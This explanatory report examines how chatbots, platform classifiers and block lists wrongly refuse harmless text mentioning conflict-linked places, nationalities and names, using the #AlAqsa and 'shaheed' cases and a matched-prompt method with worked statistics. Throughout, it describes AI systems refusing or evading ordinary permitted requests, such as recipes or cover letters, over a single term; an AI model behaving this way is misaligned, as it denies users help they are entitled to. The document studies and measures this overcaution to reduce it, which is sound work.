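# False refusals of harmless text about places, nationalities and names linked to conflict or sanctions

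## How a harmless mention of a place or name gets blocked

Chatbots, social media platforms and banks automatically check text to prevent harm, and these checks sometimes stop harmless text. The error is called a false refusal when a chatbot declines all or part of a request it should have answered, over-enforcement when a platform removes or penalises a post that broke no rule, and a false match when a bank gets a screening alert on someone other than the listed person. Some of these errors involve a conflict-linked term, which is a place, nationality, ethnic group or personal name that people or data associate with violence or sanctions. Examples include "Gaza", "Syrian", and a surname that a militia leader shares with thousands of other people.

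The hashtag #AlAqsa is a well-documented example. On 7 May 2021, Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the third-holiest site in Islam, during prayers. Instagram users posted videos of the violence under #AlAqsa and its Arabic spellings. BuzzFeed News reported the following week that Instagram had removed some of these posts and hidden others from search. Some users got a notice that mentioned "violence or dangerous organizations".

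The chain of events starts with the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions. OFAC added the "Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade" to its sanctions list on 27 March 2002, according to its *FTO & SDGT Designations* (2002). The group, usually called the Brigades, is an armed Palestinian coalition in the West Bank.

*Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), a wider review that Meta commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), traces the next step. While taking terms from an updated Treasury list that included the Brigades, a worker in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a block list, a set of words and names that are blocked whenever they appear. Instagram, which is owned by Meta (then still called Facebook), then hid the hashtag from its search results. The block list entry lacked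 the words "Martyrs Brigade", which were in the Treasury's entry, so it matched the name of a place of worship and every post about it. BSR does not explain where those words were dropped. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published a reason the next day.

Staff at Meta had already noticed the problem. One employee filed a grievance over the removal of an infographic about the mosque and learned that it was removed for mentioning "alaqsa", supposedly a designated organisation, meaning one that a government or platform has formally listed as sanctioned, terrorist or dangerous. Instagram restored the image. A member of the policy team then wrote, in an internal post that BuzzFeed News saw, that Meta's rules did not call for removing mentions of places that merely share a name with a designated organisation. An employee said it was as if a platform took down posts for mentioning Washington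 because a designated group was called Washington's troublemakers.

Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, did not believe the explanation. Zeitoon told BuzzFeed News that the company employed leading terrorism experts, who could surely tell the mosque from the Brigades. They may well have been able to, but according to BSR, the process let an outsourced worker add a keyword without their approval. BSR's account does not fully explain the removed posts. A hashtag block hides search results but leaves the post itself in place, so another filter or a human reviewer presumably made the same mistake and removed the infographic.

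BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve such keywords and that Meta vet new entries. Meta (2022) replied that it now sent keywords from outsourced providers to internal expert teams for approval, and Meta (2023) said it knew of no comparable error since. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four already carried out by September 2022. Meta's statements about its progress are all self-reported.

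### What a sanctions list restricts

According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, the Treasury's list names people and companies that targeted countries own or control, or that act for those countries, along with terrorists, drug traffickers and others whom the office lists individually. The US government blocks their assets, and US persons may generally not deal with them, for example through payments, sales or services. The list does not forbid mentioning their names.

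US law treats mentioning a listed party differently from doing business with one. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide authority over property and payments (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). That authority does not cover personal communication that transfers nothing of value. It also does not cover the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and news feeds, with some exceptions for controlled exports.

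A separate statute makes it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The Supreme Court upheld it six to three in 2010 in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington excerpt. The majority wrote that people may speak and write freely about the two groups at issue, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers. The statute does cover some speech directed to such a group or coordinated with it, such as training its members to petition the United Nations. The dissenters would have protected more speech, so the justices agreed that people may mention a listed group.

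A platform has a reason to look for listed names. If the Brigades opened an account, hosting it might count as support, and BSR accepts that Meta, as a US company, has to comply with the relevant law. The names help to find such accounts, but they are poor evidence about a user who is talking about a mosque.

### Four places where a block can arise

#AlAqsa was mainly a block-list error, and block lists are the simplest case. Each entry either appears in a text or does not, and the surrounding words make no difference. A conflict-linked term comes to stand in for danger when somebody enters a fragment of a listed name, or a full name that innocent people share. (Banks also screen for near matches, which widens the net.) The fragment "Aqsa" was an easy one to pick up. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* gives 21 aliases for another listed body, the Al-Aqsa Foundation, and every one of them contains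 some spelling of the word. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations* (2016) adds a third organisation, Jund al-Aqsa in Syria.

BSR points out that legal designations of terrorist organisations around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that have identified as Muslim. A block list built from those designations, even if copied perfectly, will therefore contain more Arabic and Muslim names than others, and will block more innocent people and places with similar names.

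A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. People label a large number of examples as acceptable or not, training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels, and the operator picks a score above which the system blocks text. The model can learn to associate a word with abuse even if nobody has put that word on a list of forbidden terms. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) explains that terms for certain ethnic groups become tied to the toxic label because those groups are frequent victims of harassment. If most of the comments in the training data that contain "Palestinian" are abuse of Palestinians, the word itself raises the score, even in a later post about a Palestinian wedding. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, also attribute the association to skewed training data.

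The same thing can happen with whole subjects. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, describes cases where the model treats the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm. Errors can also come from the training labels. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers had probably reproduced the mistakes of human reviewers who did not know the dialect or the context, since the classifiers were trained on those reviewers' decisions.

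In a chatbot, the language model itself may block the text. In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and adjust the model until it produces the refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model learns to associate refusal with everything in the request, including the harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the model also learns to associate "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal.

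Developers usually mix in harmless requests with proper answers to counteract this. In the set-up that Xue and colleagues describe, training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

α × (penalty for not refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (penalty for not answering harmless ones)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. At lower values the harmless requests also train it to answer, but how much they help depends on whether they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues write about videos and filing cabinets, but the same reasoning applies to places. Suppose "Gaza" appears in fifty harmful training requests about rockets and smuggling, and in none of the harmless ones. The second penalty then doesn't directly train the model to treat a question about Gaza's beaches differently from those fifty requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) similarly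 summarizes other recent work as showing that false refusals come more from superficial cues in the wording than from what the request means in context.

Human reviewers can also block harmless text when they apply a written policy. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy bans glorification, material support and representation of designated organisations, but allows reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Reviewers have to tell these apart, perhaps in an unfamiliar dialect, and may react to a conflict-linked term instead of judging how it is used. Sometimes the policy itself builds in this shortcut. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company's approach to the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". The word has several meanings, many of which express no approval, yet Meta's approach could lead reviewers to remove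 news reports about violence. Better training cannot fix this kind of error, because the reviewers are following the rule. In the #AlAqsa case, by contrast, the written rule was sound but the block list departed from it.

These blocks can look much the same to users. A chatbot's operator may put a classifier in front of the language model, so that the classifier refuses the request before the model receives it. Errors can also spread from one layer to another, for example when a classifier is trained on reviewers' decisions. Deleting the hashtag from the block list would not fix a classifier that had learned the same association.

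### False positives and false negatives

A check can block harmless text, which is a false positive, or let harmful text through, which is a false negative. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 requests to a chatbot.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 40 (false positives) | 760 | 800 |
| Harmful requests | 150 | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, here 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. Al Hasan and Biswas call this the over-refusal rate. They call its counterpart, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, the harmful compliance rate. This would be 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent, if every request let through got a full answer. An easy mistake is to divide by the number of blocked requests instead. Of the 190 blocks in the table, 40 were of harmless requests,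 or 21 per cent, but that share depends on how many harmful requests happened to arrive, so it is a poor guide to how likely a harmless question is to be refused.

Both rates matter because a chatbot can avoid all false negatives by refusing everything, or all false positives by refusing nothing. Lowering the score at which a given classifier blocks text can reduce false negatives and add false positives, but never the reverse. Better training data or a better model can reduce both.

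The question about conflict-linked terms is whether errors on harmless text, the top row of the table, are more frequent when such a term is present, other things equal. The #AlAqsa case shows that these errors happen, and on a scale that people notice. It doesn't show how often they happen, and BSR did not say how many posts were affected.

The phrase "other things equal" matters here because block rates also depend on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose a system has the error rates in the table, blocking 5 per cent of harmless requests and 75 per cent of harmful ones, and ignores place names. If half of the requests mentioning Gaza are harmful, against a tenth of the rest, the system will block 40 per cent of the Gaza requests and 12 per cent of the others. Somebody who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the system was biased against the word. Al Hasan and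 Biswas warn about this mistake when a group appears more often in the toxic part of a test set.

Comparing only harmless requests removes that distortion but leaves a subtler one. Harmless questions about Gaza may mention rockets, tunnels or casualties more often than harmless questions about Lisbon do, and those words could trigger refusals whichever city the question is about.

There is also an argument for treating the names differently. If requests that mention a listed group are harmful more often than others, a check that ignored the name would miss some harm. I think this justifies a closer look at the rest of the request, but not much more.

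When a harmless question is blocked because of a name, the person asking gets no answer. The other words in the request are usually better evidence of what that person wants than the name is.

The cleanest comparison is the one the Facebook employee used with Washington, which changes only the name in a request to see whether the answer changes. Matched prompts are requests with identical wording except for one substituted term. The refusal gap is the difference in false refusal rate between matched prompts that differ only in the place, nationality or name.

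## Deciding which refusals are mistakes

Before anyone can calculate a refusal gap, someone has to decide which requests the system should have answered. A soup recipe from Gaza is easy to judge, but two careful people can disagree about a eulogy for a dead fighter. If they record only "mistake" or "correct", nobody can see what they disagreed about. It works better for the annotators (the people who label the cases) to answer four smaller questions about each request, write the answers down, and derive the verdict from them. They should do this before they see the system's reply, because seeing a refusal can make an innocent request look suspicious.

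### Four questions about each request

The annotator first describes what the person wants in a few words, such as "a recipe", "a summary of this article" or "a payment of $2,000", and leaves out the place, nationality or name. Some tasks are harmful whatever name appears in them. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a car bomb whether the user mentions Gaza or Lisbon.

The annotator should next ask whether a listed party would benefit. A benefit can be money, goods, services or recruits, but being discussed is not a benefit. Meta also counts passing on a group's official statements on its behalf. The annotator should check the list entry, including aliases and dates of birth, because sharing a militia leader's surname does not make a shopkeeper a listed party.

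The next step is to decide what the text does with the name. The text may only mention the name, for example in an address or as a surname. It may also report what a group did, condemn the group, or praise it. Meta publishes examples that help to separate these categories. A headline saying that al-Shabaab claimed responsibility for an attack is news reporting. The opinion that al-Qaeda is less of a threat than ISIS because it lacks money and leaders is neutral discussion. A boast that Hizbul Mujahideen is winning its war for Kashmir is glorification. Meta's reviewers remove a post if its purpose is unclear. An annotator should instead label the text "unclear" and let whoever analyses the results decide how to treat such cases by default.

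Finally, the annotator asks whether a law or a published policy requires the block. If one does, they quote the clause and note the country and the date. If nobody can find a clause, the answer is no.

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) shows what goes wrong without such a record. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for girls and women. A user clicked "report post" but never completed the complaint. The click triggered a classifier, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer, who removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation. On appeal, another Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case. Meta could not explain the two decisions because reviewers did not have to write down their reasons.

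Meta's guidance probably caused the mistake. Its internal examples of praise included content that tries to make people think more positively of a listed group, and a report of good news can look like that. The announcement may have flattered the Taliban, but the newspaper was only reporting it, which Meta's policy allowed. If the reviewers had recorded how they thought the text used the name, Meta could have found the error and corrected its guidance. Text that condemns a listed group can also be removed by mistake. In *Girls' Education in Afghanistan* (2023), Meta admits that it wrongly removed a post that condemned the Taliban's refusal to educate girls.

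### Six cases

The table applies the questions to six requests to a chatbot. The first column gives the task.

| Request | Would a listed party benefit? | Use of the name | Law or policy | Verdict on a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for muhammara, a pepper dip from Aleppo | No | Mention | None | Mistake |
| Summary of a news article about the Taliban | No | Report | None | Mistake |
| Cover letter for an Iranian engineer in Toronto | Not unless the employer is listed | Mention | None that turns on nationality alone | Mistake |
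| Eulogy for a fighter who died in battle | Usually not | Mourning, perhaps praise | Depends on the operator's policy | Mistake or operator's choice |
| Payment to a sanctioned bank | Yes | Mention | US sanctions, if they cover the operator and no licence applies | Required by law |
| Question about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 | No | Mention | Depends on the country and the operator's policy | Operator's choice or required by law |

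An annotator can easily misjudge the engineer's letter because the US does restrict services to Iran. Those restrictions depend mainly on where people live and whom they act for, and an Iranian passport does not put anyone on a sanctions list. An operator may have to keep its service out of Iran, but that's no reason to refuse to help a user in Toronto with a letter. If the engineer were applying to a company owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the annotator would have to reconsider who benefits.

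For the eulogy, the annotator needs to know who the fighter was, because many fighters never belonged to a listed organisation. If this one did, Meta's policy would treat a speech that celebrates the fighter's killings as glorification. A sister's speech about a shared childhood is harder to classify, because for groups in its most restricted tier, Meta may also remove positive references that don't glorify violence. Refusing to write the sister's speech would be a mistake unless the operator had such a rule, in which case it would be the operator's choice.

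The payment request is the only one in the table where the name alone can determine whether a refusal is a mistake, because the name identifies who gets the money. The annotator should still distinguish making the transfer from discussing it. For example, a student who asks why the US sanctioned the bank should get an answer.

### Mistake, choice or legal duty

Users may get the same polite apology whether a refusal is unintended or deliberate. A false refusal is unintended if the operator's own rules do not call for it. An operator who saw it would want to fix it, as Instagram did with the infographic about the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Other refusals are deliberate. If the developer of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek wants it to decline a political question, for instance, more training data about places and names will not help. People can still object to a deliberate restriction, but that is a disagreement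 about policy, and they should count it separately from errors.

Refusals required by law are easy to confuse with refusals a company chooses. Chinese regulations require public chatbots in China to follow the state's content rules. A company elsewhere that runs the same model doesn't have to follow those rules, so it is choosing to keep the refusals. Operators also have a reason to refuse more than the law requires, since a penalty for a forbidden payment costs them more than a disappointed customer. Asking which legal clause requires a refusal shows when an operator has gone further than the law.

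The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) shows how quickly a correct label can go out of date. In late 2024 two Facebook users in Syria shared speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the armed group that was about to overthrow Bashar al-Assad. Meta listed HTS as a terrorist organisation and removed both posts within minutes. By early 2025 the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was Syria's interim president, and in February Meta told its reviewers to allow posts sharing his official communications as president. The US revoked its terrorist designation of HTS in July, but the United Nations still listed the group when the Board published its decision in October. An annotator who labels a post about HTS therefore has to record which list applied and on what date.

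The Board agreed that both posts broke Meta's rules as written. The posts passed on a listed group's messages without a clear sign that the users were reporting or discussing them, and they contained calls for violence. But a majority ordered Meta to restore them because civilians in a fast-moving war needed the information. A minority would have left them down because the speeches relayed orders to kill and gave civilians little they could act on. On either view, the reviewers had applied the rule correctly, and the members disagreed about whether the rule suited a war.

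Outsiders often can't see the rule behind a refusal. Meta kept the February guidance confidential until the Board announced the case. Its internal list of permitted subjects was much longer than the public one, and included elections, ceasefires, disaster relief and local services. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, complains that Meta won't disclose its list of dangerous organisations or the phrases it bans outright. An annotator who can't find out what the operator intended can only honestly label the refusal "mistake or choice, unknown".

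### The hard case of "shaheed"

For years Meta removed any post that called a listed person "shaheed". It treated the word as praise regardless of context, reasoning that "shaheed" means "martyr" and that "martyr" in English usually expresses approval. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* reviews this presumption. Meta's usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and a removal brought a "severe strike", which moved the user's account more quickly towards suspension. Meta thought the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

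"Shaheed" can refer to somebody who died in an accident, in a natural disaster, in a war or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. In an example the Board gives, Meta's reviewers would have had to remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road because the road was named after a listed person and its name included "shaheed".

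This rule caused two kinds of over-removal. Meta removed posts like the complaint about the road because it had decided to treat the word as praise. It knew this and had been reconsidering the rule since 2020 without reaching agreement, so these removals were deliberate. The second kind were mistakes even by Meta's own standard. The Board thought the rule discouraged reviewers from reading the context, which led them to remove posts about people who were not on any list.

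In February 2023 Meta asked the Board to choose between three options:

1. Keep removing every post that calls a listed person "shaheed".
2. Allow such a post if it falls under an exception such as news reporting, and contains no other praise and no signal of violence.
3. Allow such a post unless it contains other praise or a signal of violence.

Reviewers need a reason to keep a post under option 2 and a reason to remove it under option 3. Meta expected option 2 to need much more human review and produce many more errors, because each exception depends on context.

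The Board published its opinion in March 2024, after a delay to study the effects of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza. It chose option 3 but reduced Meta's proposed signals of violence from six to three. It kept the depiction of a weapon and a stated intention to use or carry one, and narrowed "known real-world incidents of violence" to events that Meta had formally designated, such as terrorist attacks. It dropped military language and the destruction of property because they were too broad, and calls for violence because another rule already banned them. The exceptions would apply even to posts with a signal of violence, since news reports about a dead militant often show the person holding a gun.

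During the delay, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two supported Hamas. This is good evidence that most people were using the word to mourn or describe casualties. It is weaker evidence about the rule, because nearly all the posts mentioned no listed person or group, and the sample excluded posts Meta had already removed.

### The objection and the Board's answer

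CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, opposed the change. In *Shaheed* (2024), the group accepts that the word has legitimate uses, but says that people also use it to encourage violence, particularly against Jews. Its analysts had examined 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that CyberWell had flagged as probably antisemitic. Some praised listed people and were still online despite the ban. CyberWell wanted stricter enforcement and warned against loosening the rule while antisemitic incidents were rising. Sacha Roytman Dratwa, chief executive of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, went further and called the word "an honorific term for murderers", according to JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta's move to end ban on shaheed*.

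The Oversight Board answered that nobody had produced research showing that the word causes violence or discrimination, although in individual cases a desire for martyrdom had been linked to violent acts. It accepted that many posts together might normalise terrorism, but gave more weight to the ban's definite damage to ordinary speech. Posts that glorify or support listed people, or incite violence, would remain banned. CyberWell replied that Meta enforces those bans badly. Its 300 posts support that, but they also show that the blanket ban was not keeping such posts off Facebook. Because CyberWell picked posts that already looked antisemitic, the sample cannot show how common antisemitic posts are among all uses of the word.

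Some Board members would have kept the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to honour killers. Others preferred caution because there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. Meta could supply the data on wrongful removals by labelling a random sample of the posts it removed. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported the opinion, and had argued that automated removal of the word discriminated against Arabic speakers.

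### What changed, and what the 19.5 per cent rise means

Meta first tested the Board's three signals on real posts from countries where the word "shaheed" is common. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, but gives no figures. Meta accepted the recommendation in July 2024 and says it told the Board in October that it had updated its reviewers' guidance. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still finalising the public wording.

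The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) counted public posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The number of these posts per day was 19.5 per cent higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. If the 31,498 posts in the sample cover both periods in full, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86.

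The new policy may have caused the rise, but news events may also have caused it. Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, and Assad fell from power in December. Either event could have led more people to write about the dead. A comparison with a similar word whose rules stayed the same would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the Board gives none.

The count also includes every use of the word, whether for a listed commander, a child killed in an air strike or a man whose first name is Shaheed. The policy change concerned only listed people, so nobody can tell how many of the additional posts the old rule would have removed. The Board also did not report how many of them were news, mourning or praise. The figure therefore cannot settle the argument with CyberWell. It also leaves out posts with small audiences, such as the Hyderabad newspaper's report on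 the Taliban, which had about 300 views.

A better test would use random samples of posts from before and after the change that call a listed person "shaheed", including posts that Meta removed. Annotators who didn't know the dates could answer the four questions about each post.

### When annotators disagree

Some disagreements are factual, as when one annotator knows that a name belongs to a street, or that "shaheed" is somebody's surname, and the other does not. If neither knows, discussion won't help. Annotators also need regional knowledge to judge tone. The Oversight Board points out that people who live under an armed group may refer to it respectfully for their own safety, which an outsider could mistake for praise. At least one annotator for each case should therefore know the dialect and the region, as Meta's errors in Arabic and Hebrew also show. The case of the two Urdu-speaking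 reviewers shows that fluency alone is not enough.

Other disagreements are about judgement. Two annotators may agree on every fact about the eulogy and still differ on whether it praises violence. They should label the case separately, then compare answers question by question. Somebody can settle a disagreement over who would benefit by looking up the list entry. A third person can decide a disagreement over praise, but the record should keep both original answers. The Board's members had the full case files and months to discuss them, and still disagreed about both "shaheed" and the Syrian speeches.

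Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators label 100 refusals, each calls 80 of them mistakes, and they agree on 84. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

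The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It's best to calculate it separately for each question and each language, since a good overall score can hide poor agreement on praise in one dialect.

Systems often refuse disputed requests at the highest rate, so leaving them out can lower the measured false refusal rate. Suppose both annotators call 400 requests harmless and the system refuses 20 of them, a false refusal rate of 5 per cent. They disagree on another 25 requests, of which the system refuses 15. If those 25 count as harmless, the rate is 35 out of 425, or 8.2 per cent. A tester should publish both figures, along with the disputed requests.

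## Measuring the gap with matched prompts

Once annotators have agreed on a set of harmless requests, a tester can measure the refusal gap by writing each one in two versions, one with a conflict-linked term and one with an ordinary term. Researchers tried similar substitutions on toxicity classifiers before chatbots were in wide use. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes a test that swapped people's names in sentences from four collections of text. On average, the toxicity scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring names in the same sentence differed by over 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter might still have treated both versions alike, because the difference matters only if the operator's threshold falls between the two scores.

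Chatbots are harder to test than classifiers because they reply in free text, which somebody has to label, and they may answer the same question differently each time.

### Writing the requests

The tasks should be ones that people bring to a chatbot, such as translating a letter, planning a trip or summarising an article. Ordinary requests produce few refusals, so researchers often use more provocative prompts. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 prompts that look risky but are meant to be harmless. One is a request for motorcycle tricks that could cause serious injury "if not executed perfectly", which few people would type. The researchers also made a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three large models had refused, and they warn that it exaggerates refusal rates. Such prompts are useful for finding weak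 spots, but they don't measure how often an operator's chatbot turns away a customer with a Syrian address.

The choice of task can affect refusal rates more than the choice of term. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to take on identities, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and then do a simple task. On average, the models refused 14.7 per cent of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6 per cent to rate its politeness, and 1.4 per cent to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Because results can vary this much by task, it's safer to include several kinds and report each separately.

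The tester then turns each task into a template with a slot in it, such as "Write a birthday message for my colleague, who grew up in PLACE." Nationalities and personal names need separate templates, because a filter may react to "Syrian" and not to "Syria". Each task should also have several wordings; Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used nine.

Matched prompts should differ in only one term. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else. Each request included one nationality, as in "a Chinese logistics supervisor", and separate background instructions gave the user's country. The main comparisons swapped the two countries, so both changed at once. On control requests, which shifted nobody's power, the models refused more often if either the user or the person in the request came from China or one of its allies.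 These two effects cancelled out in the swap and appeared only when the researchers estimated each one separately.

Some substitutions change what the request means. "Is it safe to visit PLACE next month?" has different correct answers for Gaza and Lisbon, and a chatbot that advises against one of the trips hasn't refused the request. "How do I send $2,000 to my cousin in PLACE?" may raise sanctions issues in only one version. Annotators should check that both versions of every pair are harmless, and drop the pair if either isn't. Somebody who knows the region should also read the completed prompts, because a template about ski resorts makes no sense with "Gaza" in the slot, and a chatbot may decline for that reason alone.

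### Choosing comparison terms

Comparing Gaza with both Lisbon and Amman, the capital of Jordan, helps a tester distinguish a chatbot's reaction to the region from its reaction to Gaza. Lisbon differs from Gaza in more than its link to conflict, and a chatbot might refuse more prompts about any Arab city. Amman keeps the region similar, but if the chatbot refuses prompts about Amman and Gaza equally often, a tester who compares only those two will find no gap and miss that both are refused more often than Lisbon.

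The terms should also be about equally common in ordinary text. A model may reply that it has little information about an obscure town, which is easy to mistake for evasion. Unfamiliar names may affect classifiers too. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) tested this by replacing the names in tweets with common names from different countries and checking whether changes in the classifiers' output correlated with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Matching the length of the names is a smaller precaution, because models read text in short chunks called tokens and a long or rare name takes up more of them.

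No city matches Gaza on region, frequency and length at once, so it's best to use four or five comparison terms that each match it on at least one of these. One of them can be an invented place. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a fictional setting to separate sensitivity to China from a general reaction to place names. If a chatbot refuses requests about an invented town as often as requests about Gaza, the word "Gaza" probably isn't the cause. An invented name shouldn't be the only comparison, though, because it never appears in ordinary text.

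With several comparison terms, the tester can also compare them with each other. Martorell and colleagues swapped pairs of neutral countries and found no bias beyond chance, which suggests that their method doesn't produce false gaps. If Amman and Lisbon differed by four points, the same gap for Gaza would be much weaker evidence of bias.

### Repeating prompts and labelling replies

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, the replies to between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts got at least two different labels. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, the label changed for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts. Some of those changes came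 from the model that labelled the replies.

Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are only a rough guide for testing false refusals, because Larsen used harmful prompts and fairly small models. The chatbot will probably be more consistent on a birthday message.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeating prompts, unless that is the setting people use, because it changes the behaviour under test. If a chatbot normally refuses a certain prompt three times in ten, it might answer every time at temperature zero, and the tester would record no problem.

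Repeating prompts has diminishing returns. In an example of Miller's, where prompts vary widely in difficulty, two replies per prompt reduce the variance of the result by a third compared with one reply, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, so after about four the money is better spent on new prompts. A tester who sends 400 pairs five times each still has a sample of 400 pairs, with an average refusal rate for each version. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), testers who pair prompts and average repeated replies can detect differences several times smaller than they could with a simple comparison.

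The tester then labels each reply as answered, evasive or refused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, base such labels on what the reply delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree and then don't do it. In their study of harmful requests, the model never directly said no in about 10 per cent of the refusals. If a user asks for a recipe from Gaza and gets a paragraph about the region's history, the reply is evasive, even if it sounds friendly. Sometimes a safety filter blocks the request and the user sees only an error message. That counts as a refusal, but the tester should record it separately because the language model may not have caused it.

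Studies define refusal differently. Martorell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no significant help with the request. Cui and colleagues also counted replies that only suggested something else. It's worth calculating the gap twice, once for refusals alone and once for refusals and evasive answers together. If a chatbot evades questions about Gaza without refusing them, the gap will appear only in the second figure.

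### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 matched pairs, each from its own template, and one reply to every prompt. The chatbot refuses 24 of the 400 prompts with the conflict-linked term and 6 of the 400 with the comparison term.

| | Refuses comparison version | Answers comparison version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses conflict-linked version | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Answers conflict-linked version | 2 | 374 | 376 |
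| Total | 6 | 394 | 400 |

The false refusal rates are 6 per cent and 1.5 per cent, so the refusal gap is 4.5 percentage points. Only the 22 pairs with different outcomes contribute to it. Call the 20 pairs where the chatbot refuses only the conflict-linked version b, the 2 pairs where it refuses only the comparison version c, and the total number of pairs n:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n = (20 − 2) ÷ 400 = 4.5 points

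A different set of 400 templates would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary. Miller's general formula for paired data, applied to refusals, becomes:

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ (n × (n − 1))]

The standard error of the gap is 1.15 points. The 95 per cent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.2 to 6.8 points. A tester who treated the two sets of prompts as unrelated would get a wider interval, about 1.9 to 7.1 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the chatbot often refuses both versions of the same request.

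McNemar's test checks whether a split of 20 to 2 could easily be luck. If the term made no difference, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of getting 0, 1 or 2 heads in 22 tosses, then doubles the sum to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) ÷ 2²² ≈ 0.00012

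So luck alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 8,000 tests.

The exact test is too cautious when few pairs differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The test is meant to raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, but it averaged only 2 per cent, so it also misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 per cent in their scenarios. In the worked example it gives a p-value of 0.00007, which makes no practical difference. With a split of 7 to 1, however, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

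A small p-value doesn't mean that the gap is large, and neither does a high value of (b − c) ÷ (b + c), the measure that Martorell and colleagues use. That measure is 0.82 here, and it would still be 0.82 if the 22 pairs came from a test of 4,000 pairs, although the gap would then be less than half a percentage point. Users care about the gap, so the tester should report it with its interval.

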